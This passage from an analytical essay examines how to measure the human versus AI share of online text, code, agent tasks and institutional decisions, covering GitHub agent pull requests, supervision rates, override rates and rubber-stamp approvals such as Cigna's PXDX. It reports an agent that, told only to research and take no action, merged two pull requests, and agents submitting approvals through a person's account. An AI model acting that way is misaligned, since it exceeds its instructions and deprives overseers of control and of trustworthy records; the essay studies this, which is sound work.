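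If AI's true share stays at 30% while a detector's sensitivity drops from 90% to 40%, with specificity at 99%, the measured share falls from 28% to 13%, wrongly suggesting a return to human writing. A similar loss of sensitivity may explain the dip in He and Govindan's figures, from 25.0% of sites first archived in early 2025 to 20.9% of those from early 2026. It is less likely to explain Graphite's plateau, because Graphite's detectors did well on models that were new at the time.

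### Accounts, posts and views

Social media can also be measured by counting accounts. In 2022 Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter and then tried to back out, arguing in part that the company had understated its number of bots. Twitter estimated that false or spam accounts were fewer than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users". Musk said the share was at least 20%. He bought the company that October, before any court had ruled on the dispute.

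Twitter's denominator was the number of accounts that used the service on a given day in a way that let Twitter show them adverts, excluding accounts it had already identified as spam. That makes sense for an advertiser, who wants to know how many of the accounts Twitter charges for are fake. But it doesn't measure how much of what people read came from bots.

For example, suppose 95 million people each post once a day and 5 million bots each post 50 times a day. A person's post gets 100 views on average, and a bot's post gets one.

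| Unit of count | People | Bots | Bot share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 95 million | 5 million | 5% |
| Posts | 95 million | 250 million | 72% |
| Views | 9.5 billion | 250 million | 2.6% |

Twitter could have been right about accounts even if someone who searched for the newest posts on a topic saw mostly posts by bots. Such a gap between accounts and posts is realistic, since the Pew Research Center estimated in 2018 that automated accounts posted about two thirds of the links to popular websites on Twitter. The bots' share of views is harder to guess, because a bot that reaches a trending topic can get many views.

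More recent studies mostly look for AI text instead of bots. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of the discussion site Reddit, cites an earlier estimate that about 2.5% of 982,000 Reddit posts were AI-generated. Estimates for the publishing site Medium and the question-and-answer site Quora were roughly 40%. The Reddit sample ran from January 2022 to July 2024, with about a third of that period before ChatGPT's release. If the posts were spread evenly and the early ones contained no AI text, the share after the release was closer to 4%.

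The share of text written by AI doesn't measure the share of bots, because a person can paste a chatbot's answer into a post and a bot can repost what a person wrote. Detectors also perform poorly on short texts, so Visokay and colleagues excluded anything under 500 characters. That rules out most individual posts and comments.

### Agents and their owners on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a social network where AI agents post and people are only supposed to watch. Within days it advertised about 1.5 million registered agents. The security firm Wiz then found the site's database exposed and reported that about 17,000 people owned those agents, an average of 88 each.

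The human share of Moltbook is 0% by design if we credit each account to whatever posts from it, and 100% if we credit it to its owner. Counting owners also reduces the number of participants from 1.5 million to 17,000. Neither count shows how many agents were active. Wiz found that anyone could register agents in bulk with a simple script, so a few people may have created most of the 1.5 million accounts.

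The 0% is doubtful as well. Moltbook had no way to check that an account belonged to an AI, so people could pose as agents and inflate the machine share. Even a genuine agent might post what its owner told it to write. On most sites, the worry is instead that bots pose as people and inflate the human share.

Accounts are a poor unit of measurement when they are free to create. If one owner had registered another 1.5 million agents that never posted, the number of accounts on the network would have doubled with no new messages.

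### When a recommendation system directs attention

Weighting content by attention solves much of this problem, since silent accounts and unread pages are no longer counted. It is also close to Kulveit and colleagues' proposal to track the makeup of widely consumed content. But attention depends partly on what a platform chooses to display.

Wendel reported that Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. AI tracks' 1–3% share of streams is therefore partly the result of company policy. Suppose that listeners choose 70% of streams themselves and the service recommends the other 30%. If AI tracks make up 3% of what listeners choose and none of what the service recommends, their overall share is 2.1%. If they instead made up about 50% of recommendations, matching their share of uploads, their overall share would be about 17%, even though listeners'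 own choices were the same.

An attention-weighted share is still a fair description of what people hear, but it's a poor measure of what they want, and it can stay the same even when people lose influence. On a video app where people make every video and a learned model picks what each viewer sees next, the human share of views is 100%, yet people choose almost nothing they watch. If the model starts showing angrier videos more often, creators will probably make more of them, and the share will remain at 100%.

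One remedy would be to record who made each item separately from who or what selected it, much as EU trade reports separate the investment decision from the execution. This would distinguish a song that a listener searched for by name from the same song in an automatic playlist. Platforms presumably already have this information, because they need it to improve their recommendations.

Weighting pages by views is also the wrong way to measure some of the effects of published text. Companies train language models on much of the crawlable web, including pages that hardly anyone visits, so a page with no readers could still influence what a chatbot tells millions of people. The share of pages that contain AI text, 24%, may be more informative about this influence than any count of views. Weighting each page by how often developers use it in training would be better still.

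## Who starts, does and checks work given to AI agents

Software developers log each stage of their work, which makes it possible to separate whoever asked for a change from whoever made it. Many keep their code on GitHub, a site that stores programs and their edit history. A developer saves edits in batches called commits, then opens a pull request, which proposes adding them to the program. Others may review the proposal, and somebody merges it, which adds the edits to the program. GitHub records which account took each step, and coding agents can now take all of them. An agent told to fix a login bug can read the code, edit it, run the tests and open a pull request.

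### Published shares of AI-written code

Most public figures cover only the writing of code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports a figure from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and a survey by the software company Sonar. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, gives the figure for Anthropic, and Anthropic's *Q&A* with Spotify's chief architect gives the one for Spotify. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) covers a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. GitHub published its own count in *Octoverse* (2026), an annual review of activity on the site.

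| Whose code | AI share | Unit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | "Code", with no unit | How anyone counted it |
| Google, April 2026 | 75% | New code | Older code still in use |
| Spotify | 73% | Pull requests | Their size, and people's edits to them |
| JetBrains survey, 2026 | 47% | Survey answers about new code | Whatever developers misjudge |
| Sonar survey, 2025 | 42% | Developers' estimates for code they contributed | The difference between writing and helping |
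| GitHub, September 2026 | Over 40% | Pull requests that an agent drafted first | Agents that GitHub didn't detect |

The figures for Anthropic and Google could refer to characters, lines or commits, and the choice of unit can greatly change the AI share. If an AI tool writes ten test files of 200 lines each, a person makes 90 one-line fixes, and each file and each fix is a separate commit, the tool has written 96% of the lines but made 10% of the commits.

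The figures differ partly because they come from different dates. Google's share was 50% in the autumn of 2025, much closer to Sonar's 42% for that year. But Sonar's respondents also counted code that AI had "significantly assisted", so their figure for code that AI wrote outright would have been lower.

The share of pull requests that GitHub detected as opened by coding agents rose from 17% in March 2026 to over 40% in September, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). Agents opened 110 million in September, about six times as many as in March. These figures imply that pull requests with no detected agent also grew, from about 90 million a month to as many as 165 million, even as their share fell from 83% to under 60%. As with web traffic, people's share can fall without people doing less. Some of that growth could also come from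 agents that GitHub missed, since the company treats its count as a minimum.

Outsiders have to identify agents' work from the marks agents leave, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) found marks on 32.5% of the public pull requests it sampled up to late September. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) put the share with an agent as co-author at 10% in May, up from 2% in October 2025, across a million important open-source projects.

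Many agents do not disclose themselves. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) classified about 349,000 pull requests for code that sets up servers and networks. Disclosed agents made 3% of them. Adding the undisclosed agents that the researchers identified raises the share to 11%, and adding ordinary automation bots raises it to 43%. A report that counts all automation could therefore give a share 14 times as large as one that counts only disclosed agents.

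Counts of merged changes can mislead too. Anthropic (2026) reports merging around 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day in September. In *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on the 9th. The May figure is an average, so comparing it with what seems to be the busiest day exaggerates the growth. The unit also changed over the summer, when Anthropic replaced pull requests with change requests in a new in-house system. If change requests are smaller than pull requests, the count would have grown faster than the work.

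### When agents assign tasks to other agents

AI agents can write 90% of the lines of code in a project while people start and approve all of the work. Suppose a small company's staff write up 50 tasks for a booking app. Agents do 40 of them and produce 9,000 lines of code, and people do the other 10 and produce 1,000 lines. Each task leads to one pull request, which a person approves.

The company then lets its agents delegate. People still write up the same 50 tasks, but each agent splits its task into five smaller ones and opens them for other agents. It merges their work into a working copy without asking anyone, then submits the combined change to a person. The app ends up with the same 10,000 lines.

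| What is counted | Human share before | Human share after |
|---|---|---|
| Lines, by who wrote them | 10% | 10% |
| Tasks, by who opened them | 50 of 50, or 100% | 50 of 250, or 20% |
| Tasks, by who gave the original instruction | 100% | 100% |
| Approvals of changes to the app itself | 50 of 50, or 100% | 50 of 50, or 100% |
| Approvals of all merges, including working copies | 50 of 50, or 100% | 50 of 250, or 20% |

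The change doesn't affect the share of lines. The share of tasks falls by 80 percentage points, but that probably overstates the change, since splitting a task into five is mostly organisational. If each agent had split its task into 50, people's share of tasks would have been 2.4%.

Tracing each task to the original instruction avoids this problem but creates a worse one, because the human share of initiation is always 100% if a person started the system. Suppose a person switches on an agent that watches the app for errors and opens a task whenever it finds one. Every task it opens traces back to her, even years after she leaves the company.

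The share of writing done by people also doesn't measure how they spend their time. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents increased the amount of coding, but reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to more revisions, so software output rose less than coding did. A firm's employees could easily spend more hours checking code even as they write a smaller share of it.

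### Which account started, reviewed and merged the work

GitHub's records identify accounts, and an agent may use its own account or someone else's. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) sorted 29,585 pull requests from five coding tools by who started them and who merged them. Agents started at least 96% of those made with Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while people started at least 95.6% of those made with OpenAI's tools and Claude Code.

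Chung and Hassan treated whichever account made the first commit as having started the work. But *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) explains that Copilot and Devin open pull requests from bot accounts, while Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex use the developer's own account. The difference between the tools may therefore largely reflect which account each one uses. Cursor fits this explanation less well, since it mostly opens pull requests under the developer's account but its work was still counted as agent-started.

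Under Chung and Hassan's rule, agents started about 30% of the pull requests across all five tools. If we credited whoever wrote the first code, the agents' share would probably be close to 100%, because all of these pull requests were made with coding agents. Crediting whoever asked for the work might bring the share close to zero.

People appeared to do almost all of the merging. Bot accounts made only 54 merges, or 0.24% of the total, and a human had reviewed 33 of them first. But nearly all of the data comes from the spring and summer of 2025, and a merge from a person's account doesn't prove that a person made it.

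In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) could examine who started, did and checked work at his own company, a London startup, because he had saved transcripts of his agents' work. One agent wrote instructions for others and ran the merges, another relayed approvals, and some started more agents to do single steps. They all used Manji's GitHub account.

Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the company merged 263 changes into the main version of its product, not counting routine updates by bots. GitHub showed that each had an approval from someone other than its author. For 71 of them, an agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. He had made some of those decisions himself and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which. The human share of approvals is 100% if we count by account and 73% if we credit those 71 to agents. The 73% may still be too high, since Manji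 had no transcripts from the other engineers' machines.

The original instruction can be a poor description of what an agent did. In August, according to Manji's records, an agent told to research a question and take no action merged two pull requests. Tracing those merges to the instruction would count them as human-initiated, even though the instruction forbade them.

Reviews can look human or automated depending on how we count pull requests reviewed by both people and agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 71% of agent-written pull requests had a recorded review. Of those, 58% had reviews only from agents, 34% from both agents and people, and 8% only from people. People therefore reviewed 42% of this group and agents reviewed 92%. Human participation falls to 30% when the denominator also includes agent-written pull requests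 with no recorded review.

Reviewing is also separate from final approval. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) reported that AI reviewed nearly every pull request, but people still decided whether to approve them. AI's share was thus close to 100% for reviews and zero for approvals. The value of such approvals depends on how carefully people look at the code, which GitHub's records don't show.

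### How often people intervene

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed public data on supervision during a task, from late 2025 and early 2026. It uses three units. A session is a whole sitting with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working to when it stops, and a tool call is a single action, such as running a command.

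| Measure | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| User lets Claude act without approving each step | Session | About 20% for newer users, over 40% after 750 sessions |
| User interrupts Claude | Turn | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
| A person appears to be involved | Tool call | 87% on the simplest tasks, 67% on complex ones |

The session and turn figures come from Claude Code, while the tool calls come from Anthropic's API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. Many of those tool calls have nothing to do with Claude Code, so subtracting one row from another would be meaningless.

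Experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often per turn. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action in advance to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but turns can contain different amounts of work. Suppose new users interrupt 5% of turns that contain 10 actions each, and experienced users interrupt 9% of turns that contain 30. New users would then interrupt once per 200 actions and experienced users once per 333, so experienced users would interrupt less often per action despite interrupting more turns. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks could also explain the rise in interruptions.

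Interruptions look much more common per session than per turn. If each turn has a 9% chance of an interruption, independently of the others, a session of ten turns has a 61% chance of at least one.

The tool call figures rely on Claude's classification of whether a person was involved. When Anthropic checked, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement but sometimes found involvement where there was none. The 73% of all tool calls that appeared to have a person in the loop is therefore best read as an upper limit. However, a customer's staff may check an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

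Auto-approval figures also depend on the product's default settings. During the study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed that setting. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, most plans now start in a mode that doesn't require manual approval of each action. This change will presumably sharply increase the share of sessions without step-by-step approval, even among users whose trust in Claude hasn't changed.

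### Chats and business requests

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, divides use into augmentation and automation. In augmentation, the user works with Claude, for example to learn something, revise a draft or get feedback. "Automation" here means that the user hands the task over to Claude, which is narrower than the usual meaning, where anything run by a program counts.

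For the September 2025 edition, Anthropic found automation in 77% of business uses through the API but only about 50% of use in the chat app. The two shares count different units, so they don't show that businesses delegate about one and a half times as much as individuals. The unit in the chat app is a conversation, which could last an hour. API use arrives as separate requests from software, and Anthropic had no reliable way to join requests into sessions when it studied agents' autonomy. If a shop's program sends Claude 10,000 customer emails to sort, one manager's decision could produce thousands of automated records.

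Augmentation's share of chat conversations has barely changed since, at 52% in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026, PPC Land reports. People may still have been delegating more work to AI outside these chats. Suppose that 50 of 100 conversations are collaborative and 50 are delegated, and that users then move ten of the delegated tasks to a coding agent outside the sample. The augmentation share of the remaining chats rises to 56%, although nobody has taken any work back from AI.

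The API trend is less clear. For the week of 5 to 12 February, Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes a slight rise in augmentation in API traffic, while PPC Land describes a sharp fall in automation. Both can be right only if the share of traffic in neither category grew. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) changed the sampling and grouped ordinary chats with Cowork, an agent product, so its conversation totals aren't directly comparable with the earlier chat totals.

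### Ten actions or a thousand

Extra actions by an agent lower a person's share of events even if she does as much as before, as with the agent that loaded more pages to buy running shoes. If she gives one instruction and checks the result at the end, she accounts for 2 of 12 events (17%) when the agent takes 10 actions, and 2 of 1,002 (0.2%) when it takes 1,000. Measured per task, her share of starting and checking is 100% in both cases.

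If people step in c times during a task of n actions, they step in c ÷ n times per action. Doubling the number of actions halves that rate if people step in the same number of times. This could explain some of the gap between Anthropic's 87% and 67%, since approving every step becomes less practical as tasks get longer. It can't explain all of it, because Claude classified human involvement using the context of each call, not only whether someone had approved that action.

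Sampling by action adds to the effect, because long tasks contribute more actions to the sample. If agents do 90 tasks of 10 actions each and 10 tasks of 1,000 actions each, the long tasks are 10% of the tasks but 92% of the actions. If people supervise every short task and none of the long ones, they supervise 90% of tasks and 8% of actions. Anthropic acknowledges that its API sample overrepresents long tasks for this reason.

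Counting by task removes the distortion, but it hides how much each request leaves the agent to decide. Asking an agent to make a button blue and asking it to build a booking system each count as one initiation. For the booking system, the agent may have to choose what customer data to keep, how long to keep it, and who gets the room when two people book at once. A company could move from the first kind of request to the second over a year, and people would have started 100% of the tasks throughout.

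Initiation shares alone miss the choices agents make during the work, and the number of actions doesn't measure those choices very well. An agent that runs the same test 900 times makes few choices, while deleting old customer accounts may involve an important choice in a single action. Agents also hand some choices back to users. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and the most common reason it stops is to let the user choose between approaches (35% of stops).

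Counting choices would be better. Suppose that building the booking system involves 40 choices that the owner would care about. She settles 5 in her instruction, the agent asks her about 10, and it makes the other 25 alone. She therefore makes 38% of the choices, while she initiates 100% of the work and takes perhaps 1% of the actions. If a year later she writes the same kind of instruction and the agent asks about only two choices, her share of the choices falls to 18%.

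Somebody would still have to decide which choices matter, and an agent's autonomy seems to be a poor guide to that. For Anthropic, Claude rated tool calls for autonomy and risk on scales from 1 to 10. Routine checks on whether a computer system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving containers of reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk.

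## What a human approval is worth

People can approve everything a machine proposes and still decide very little. Suppose an AI system recommends how to settle 1,000 insurance claims, and employees have to sign each decision. They sign all 1,000, but they examine only 100 files and change the recommendation in 5.

| What is counted | Human share |
|---|---|
| Decisions that a person signed | 1,000 of 1,000, or 100% |
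| Decisions that a person examined | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
| Decisions that a person changed | 5 of 1,000, or 0.5% |

The share of signatures would still be 100% if the staff stopped opening files. The share of changes understates their participation because it leaves out the 95 files they read and agreed with.

The override rate is the fraction of machine proposals that a reviewer rejects or changes. In this example, it is 0.5% of all the claims, or 5% of the claims that somebody examined. Whether the 5% also applies to the other 900 claims depends on how the staff chose which files to open. If they chose at random and caught every mistake, the unopened files probably contain about 45 more mistakes. If they opened the files that looked most doubtful, the rest could contain far fewer.

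### What a low override rate can mean

A low override rate may mean that the machine is usually right. It may also mean that the reviewer defers to the machine, or has no time to find its mistakes. Let e be the fraction of proposals that are wrong, c the fraction of wrong proposals that the reviewer overrides, and f the fraction of right proposals that the reviewer overrides by mistake. Then:

> override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

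If f is zero, a machine that is wrong 0.5% of the time, with a reviewer who catches every error, gives an override rate of 0.5%. A machine that is wrong 10% of the time, with a reviewer who catches one error in twenty, gives the same rate. No errors get through in the first case, but in the second, 95 of every 1,000 decisions are still wrong after review.

A company can estimate c by planting deliberately wrong proposals among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. Once it knows c and f, it can solve the equation for e, which is the same correction that works for AI-text detectors. If the insurance staff catch half of the planted errors and never override a correct proposal, their 5 changes imply about 10 wrong proposals among the 100 files they examined. If those files were a random sample, the 1,000 claims contained about 100 errors, and the staff corrected 5 of them.

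Planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the test will overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Planting problems that the machine fails to mention also helps. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that look for security flaws in software, distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. Errors of omission don't affect the override rate, because there is no proposal to override.

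### How often people follow wrong advice

Experiments on deference to AI usually plant errors, so they can measure c directly. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what they call cognitive surrender, which Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes as uncritically accepting AI's answers instead of reasoning for oneself. Participants answered reasoning questions and could consult ChatGPT. In an experiment with 359 people, those who consulted it followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*.

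These participants therefore overrode 20.2% of wrong answers and 7.3% of right ones. If those rates stayed the same whatever the AI's accuracy, they would override 7.4% of answers from an AI that was wrong 1% of the time, and 13.8% from one that was wrong half the time. The override rate would less than double while the error rate rose fiftyfold, so someone who watched only the override rate could easily miss a serious decline in the AI's quality.

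The rate also changes with the reviewer's incentives. In a third experiment, with 450 participants, half could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reported that rejection of faulty advice rose from 20% to 42%. The feedback may explain much of that increase, and most reviewers in real jobs don't find out within seconds that they were wrong.

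*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) had similar results in five experiments. Access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" as an answer, even though the advice was usually wrong. People also became more confident, though their answers were more often incorrect. When the experimenters rewarded accuracy, participants sought advice less and overrode it more, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI.

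Professional experience helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

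| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures show that a qualified person's approval can be worth much less when the machine is wrong, which is when the approval matters most. They don't measure how often radiologists make mistakes in practice, because nobody would deploy a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

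Other experiments have found less deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. If the denominator includes trials where the advice was right, people followed more than 9% of the wrong advice, but the results would still be hard to reconcile with a general tendency to obey machines. People can evidently trust a machine too little as well as too much, so a high override rate does not prove that supervision is good.

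### Judging a case before seeing the advice

If a reviewer sees the machine's answer first and agrees with it, nobody can tell what she would have decided alone. Asking her to record her own answer first solves this problem.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathology experts, who estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a sample before seeing an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, a difference small enough to be chance. If the experts had seen the AI's estimate from the start, all 67 changes would have looked like ordinary agreement.

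The study found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, in about 7% of assessments (38 of 560). That denominator includes assessments where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so the expert could not have abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. If the expert was initially right and the AI wrong in only 100 of the 560, experts followed the wrong advice in 38% of the cases where they could have.

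This method changes the behaviour it measures. *Trusting the Tool* reviews earlier research which found that people rely less on AI when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. A company that tested its reviewers this way would probably find less deference than in their normal work. It would also have to pay them to decide each tested claim twice, so it might test only 50 of the 1,000 insurance claims.

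### Denials in 1.2 seconds

Review time is much easier to measure, because the software can log it. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system at the US health insurer Cigna. An algorithm compared each claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for each illness, and turned down claims that didn't match. PXDX was automated, but a list of this kind is not AI. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so Cigna sent the denials to its doctors to sign.

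According to company documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. A former Cigna doctor said signing 50 at a time took 10 seconds, and former employees said the doctors never saw the patients' records.

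Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. The company declined to answer further questions about how the system worked.

A measure based on signatures would put the human share of these denials at 100%. The doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each one, so it is very hard to believe that they exercised any medical judgement. But the speed doesn't show that the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PXDX, said that the system identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. If he is right, the doctors' approval added nothing, but a careful review might have reached mostly the same results.

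Appeals are a poor way to find out whether denials were right. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, and former employees said that many would just pay a bill of a few hundred dollars. One patient, himself a physician, did appeal over a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer found the test medically necessary and Cigna paid. At a 5% appeal rate, at least 95% of denials would stand, whether or not they were right.

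A very short review time can rule out real scrutiny, but a longer one doesn't prove that scrutiny happened. Cigna's targets for approving expensive treatment in advance allowed four minutes per case, according to a ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a group of US doctors who campaign for national health insurance. Medical directors complained privately that this was too short to do a good job. The time a reviewer needs depends on how hard the machine's work is to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, notes that people defer more as checking becomes harder.

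Reviewers also need the power to refuse. A bank clerk who has to write a page of justification for each override, or whose manager questions her about it, will probably override less than one who can reject a proposal with a click. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Redesigning a form so that refusing takes more work can therefore lower the override rate. An outsider interpreting that rate would need to know how much work or scrutiny a refusal brings the reviewer, and whether it stops the action or only sends it to somebody else for approval.

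### Automated detection and automated decisions

The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* is probably the largest public record of who made institutional decisions. When online platforms remove or restrict a user's content, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to explain why to the user and send a copy of the explanation to the database. Each record has one field for whether the platform used automation to find the content and another for whether the decision was fully automated, partly automated or not automated.

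| What was automated | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | July–December 2025 | 86% |
| Decision, fully | 180 days to early September 2026 | 43% |

The decision figure covers 3.8 billion records from 367 platforms. The detection figure comes from Maynard's *Two Readings of “Own Initiative” on DSA Table 6*, which lists 3.15 billion records with automated detection and 0.53 billion without. The two figures cover different periods, but the gap between them is too wide for that to explain much of it. ITIF's *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025) found a similar gap for a single day in July 2024, when 97% of detection was automated and just over half of decisions were fully automated.

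The other 57% of decisions include partly automated ones, so they can't all be attributed to people. The label also doesn't show whether a moderator studied the post for five minutes or clicked "confirm".

The totals also depend heavily on Google Shopping, which filed about 59% of all records in the second half of 2025, most of them about product listings. Maynard warns in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* that almost any sum across platforms mostly measures Google Shopping. If it changed how it handles listings, the EU-wide share of automated decisions could move by many percentage points with no change in how social networks treat their users' posts.

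Platforms label their own decisions, and the labels are often hard to believe. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared 630 million records from eight social networks with the summary reports that the same companies must publish:

- TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions as fully automated.
- Facebook and Instagram labelled none of theirs that way, although their summary reports describe extensive automated moderation.
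- X labelled nearly all of its moderation as manual, although it acted on the same day that users posted the content, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.
- Pinterest labelled 99% of its records as manual detection followed by a partly automated decision.

In its summary report, Pinterest attributes 99.4% of the measures it took on its own initiative to solely automated means. But its records make up nearly a third of all records in the database without automated detection. If Pinterest's records had matched its summary report, the EU-wide share of automated detection would have been about 90% rather than 86%. Facebook and Instagram filed 38% of the social networks' records, so their choice of label could change the combined share of fully automated decisions by up to 38 percentage points.

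Even with perfect labels, nobody could calculate an override rate from this database, because it leaves out the cases where a person overrode the program. Platforms file a record only when they restrict something. If a program flags a video and a moderator decides to leave it up, the platform files no record.

### When a score counts as the decision

Under EU data protection law, people's rights depend partly on whether a human approval is real. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Read literally, "solely" would let a company avoid the article by having an employee sign each decision.

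The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected a version of this argument in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency for the data behind it. SCHUFA described its method only in broad terms and said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

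In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refused loans to consumers with insufficient scores in almost all cases. It reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in the law, since the credit agency could avoid Article 22 by calling its score mere preparation, and the bank generally lacked the information to explain the score.

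The judgment in effect changes the attribution rule by crediting each refusal to what determined the result, rather than to whoever gave final approval, which would make every refusal human. The Court didn't say how often a bank must follow a score before the bank "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, stresses that the conclusion rests on a factual finding about what banks do, so a court might decide differently about a lender that often departed from the scores.

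The finding concerns only people with low scores, which matters when measuring reliance. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants have low scores and the bank refuses 196 of them. It also refuses 200 of the 800 applicants with good scores, perhaps because they have just lost their jobs. If a good score counts as a recommendation to lend, the bank overrode the score in 204 of 1,000 cases, or about 20%. Among applicants with low scores, it did so in 4 of 200, or 2%. The overall rate makes the bank look independent of the score, even though a low score almost always decided the outcome.

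Frequent agreement with a score is as ambiguous as a low override rate. The bank's staff may study each low-scoring applicant carefully and find that the score was right, or they may not look at all. The difference matters less to the Court, because Article 22 protects the applicant, who doesn't get the loan either way. It matters a lot for measuring human influence, because only staff who review the applicants can stop a bad score from taking effect.

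### What rare intervention can achieve

Some people would object that supervisors can be useful without intervening often. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented details) in 6.5% of an AI system's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the system usually caught these, and the combination made fewer errors overall. The 6.5% may leave out errors the cardiologists didn't notice. Still, if most of a machine's answers are good, a careful reviewer will rarely need to change one.

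Occasional checks can also deter errors. Suppose the insurer in the first example buys its AI system from a supplier who is tempted to release an update without testing it. The untested update would produce 20 wrong recommendations in 1,000. The staff examine a random 10% of the files and catch half of the errors they see, so the chance that they catch at least one of the 20 is about 64%. If the supplier would lose the contract if caught, that risk is probably enough to make it test the update, and the override rate may then fall because supervision worked. This deterrent only works if the staff open some files rather than just signing denials in batches, the supplier can't predict which files they will open, and it loses something if caught.

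A few changes may also have a large effect. If 995 of the insurance claims are for $200 each and the 5 that the staff changed are for $100,000 each, the staff changed only 0.5% of the decisions, but those decisions covered 72% of the money.

Finally, a signature gives the public somebody to hold responsible. A patient can challenge a named doctor more easily than an algorithm, and the doctor may take more care if she expects to answer for mistakes. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* cites some evidence for this, from earlier research in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced their over-reliance on automated advice. But responsibility can improve a decision only if the person who signs has the time to examine it and the authority to refuse. Otherwise, she takes the blame for mistakes by the machine that she had no way to prevent.

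## Measuring who could change the outcome

An employee who signs 1,000 decisions may have no real power to refuse any of them. Signatures, reviews and overrides record only what she did. One way to measure her influence is to ask what would have happened if she had acted differently.

By this standard, someone can have a lot of influence without doing much. A landlord who can end a lease at any time has power over the tenant even in a year when she never uses it.

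Brey (2007) argues that a theory of power needs separate accounts of power relations between agents and of empowerment. The formal measures divide in much the same way. Some identify which groups can settle a decision, while others estimate how many goals a person could achieve.

### Decisive coalitions

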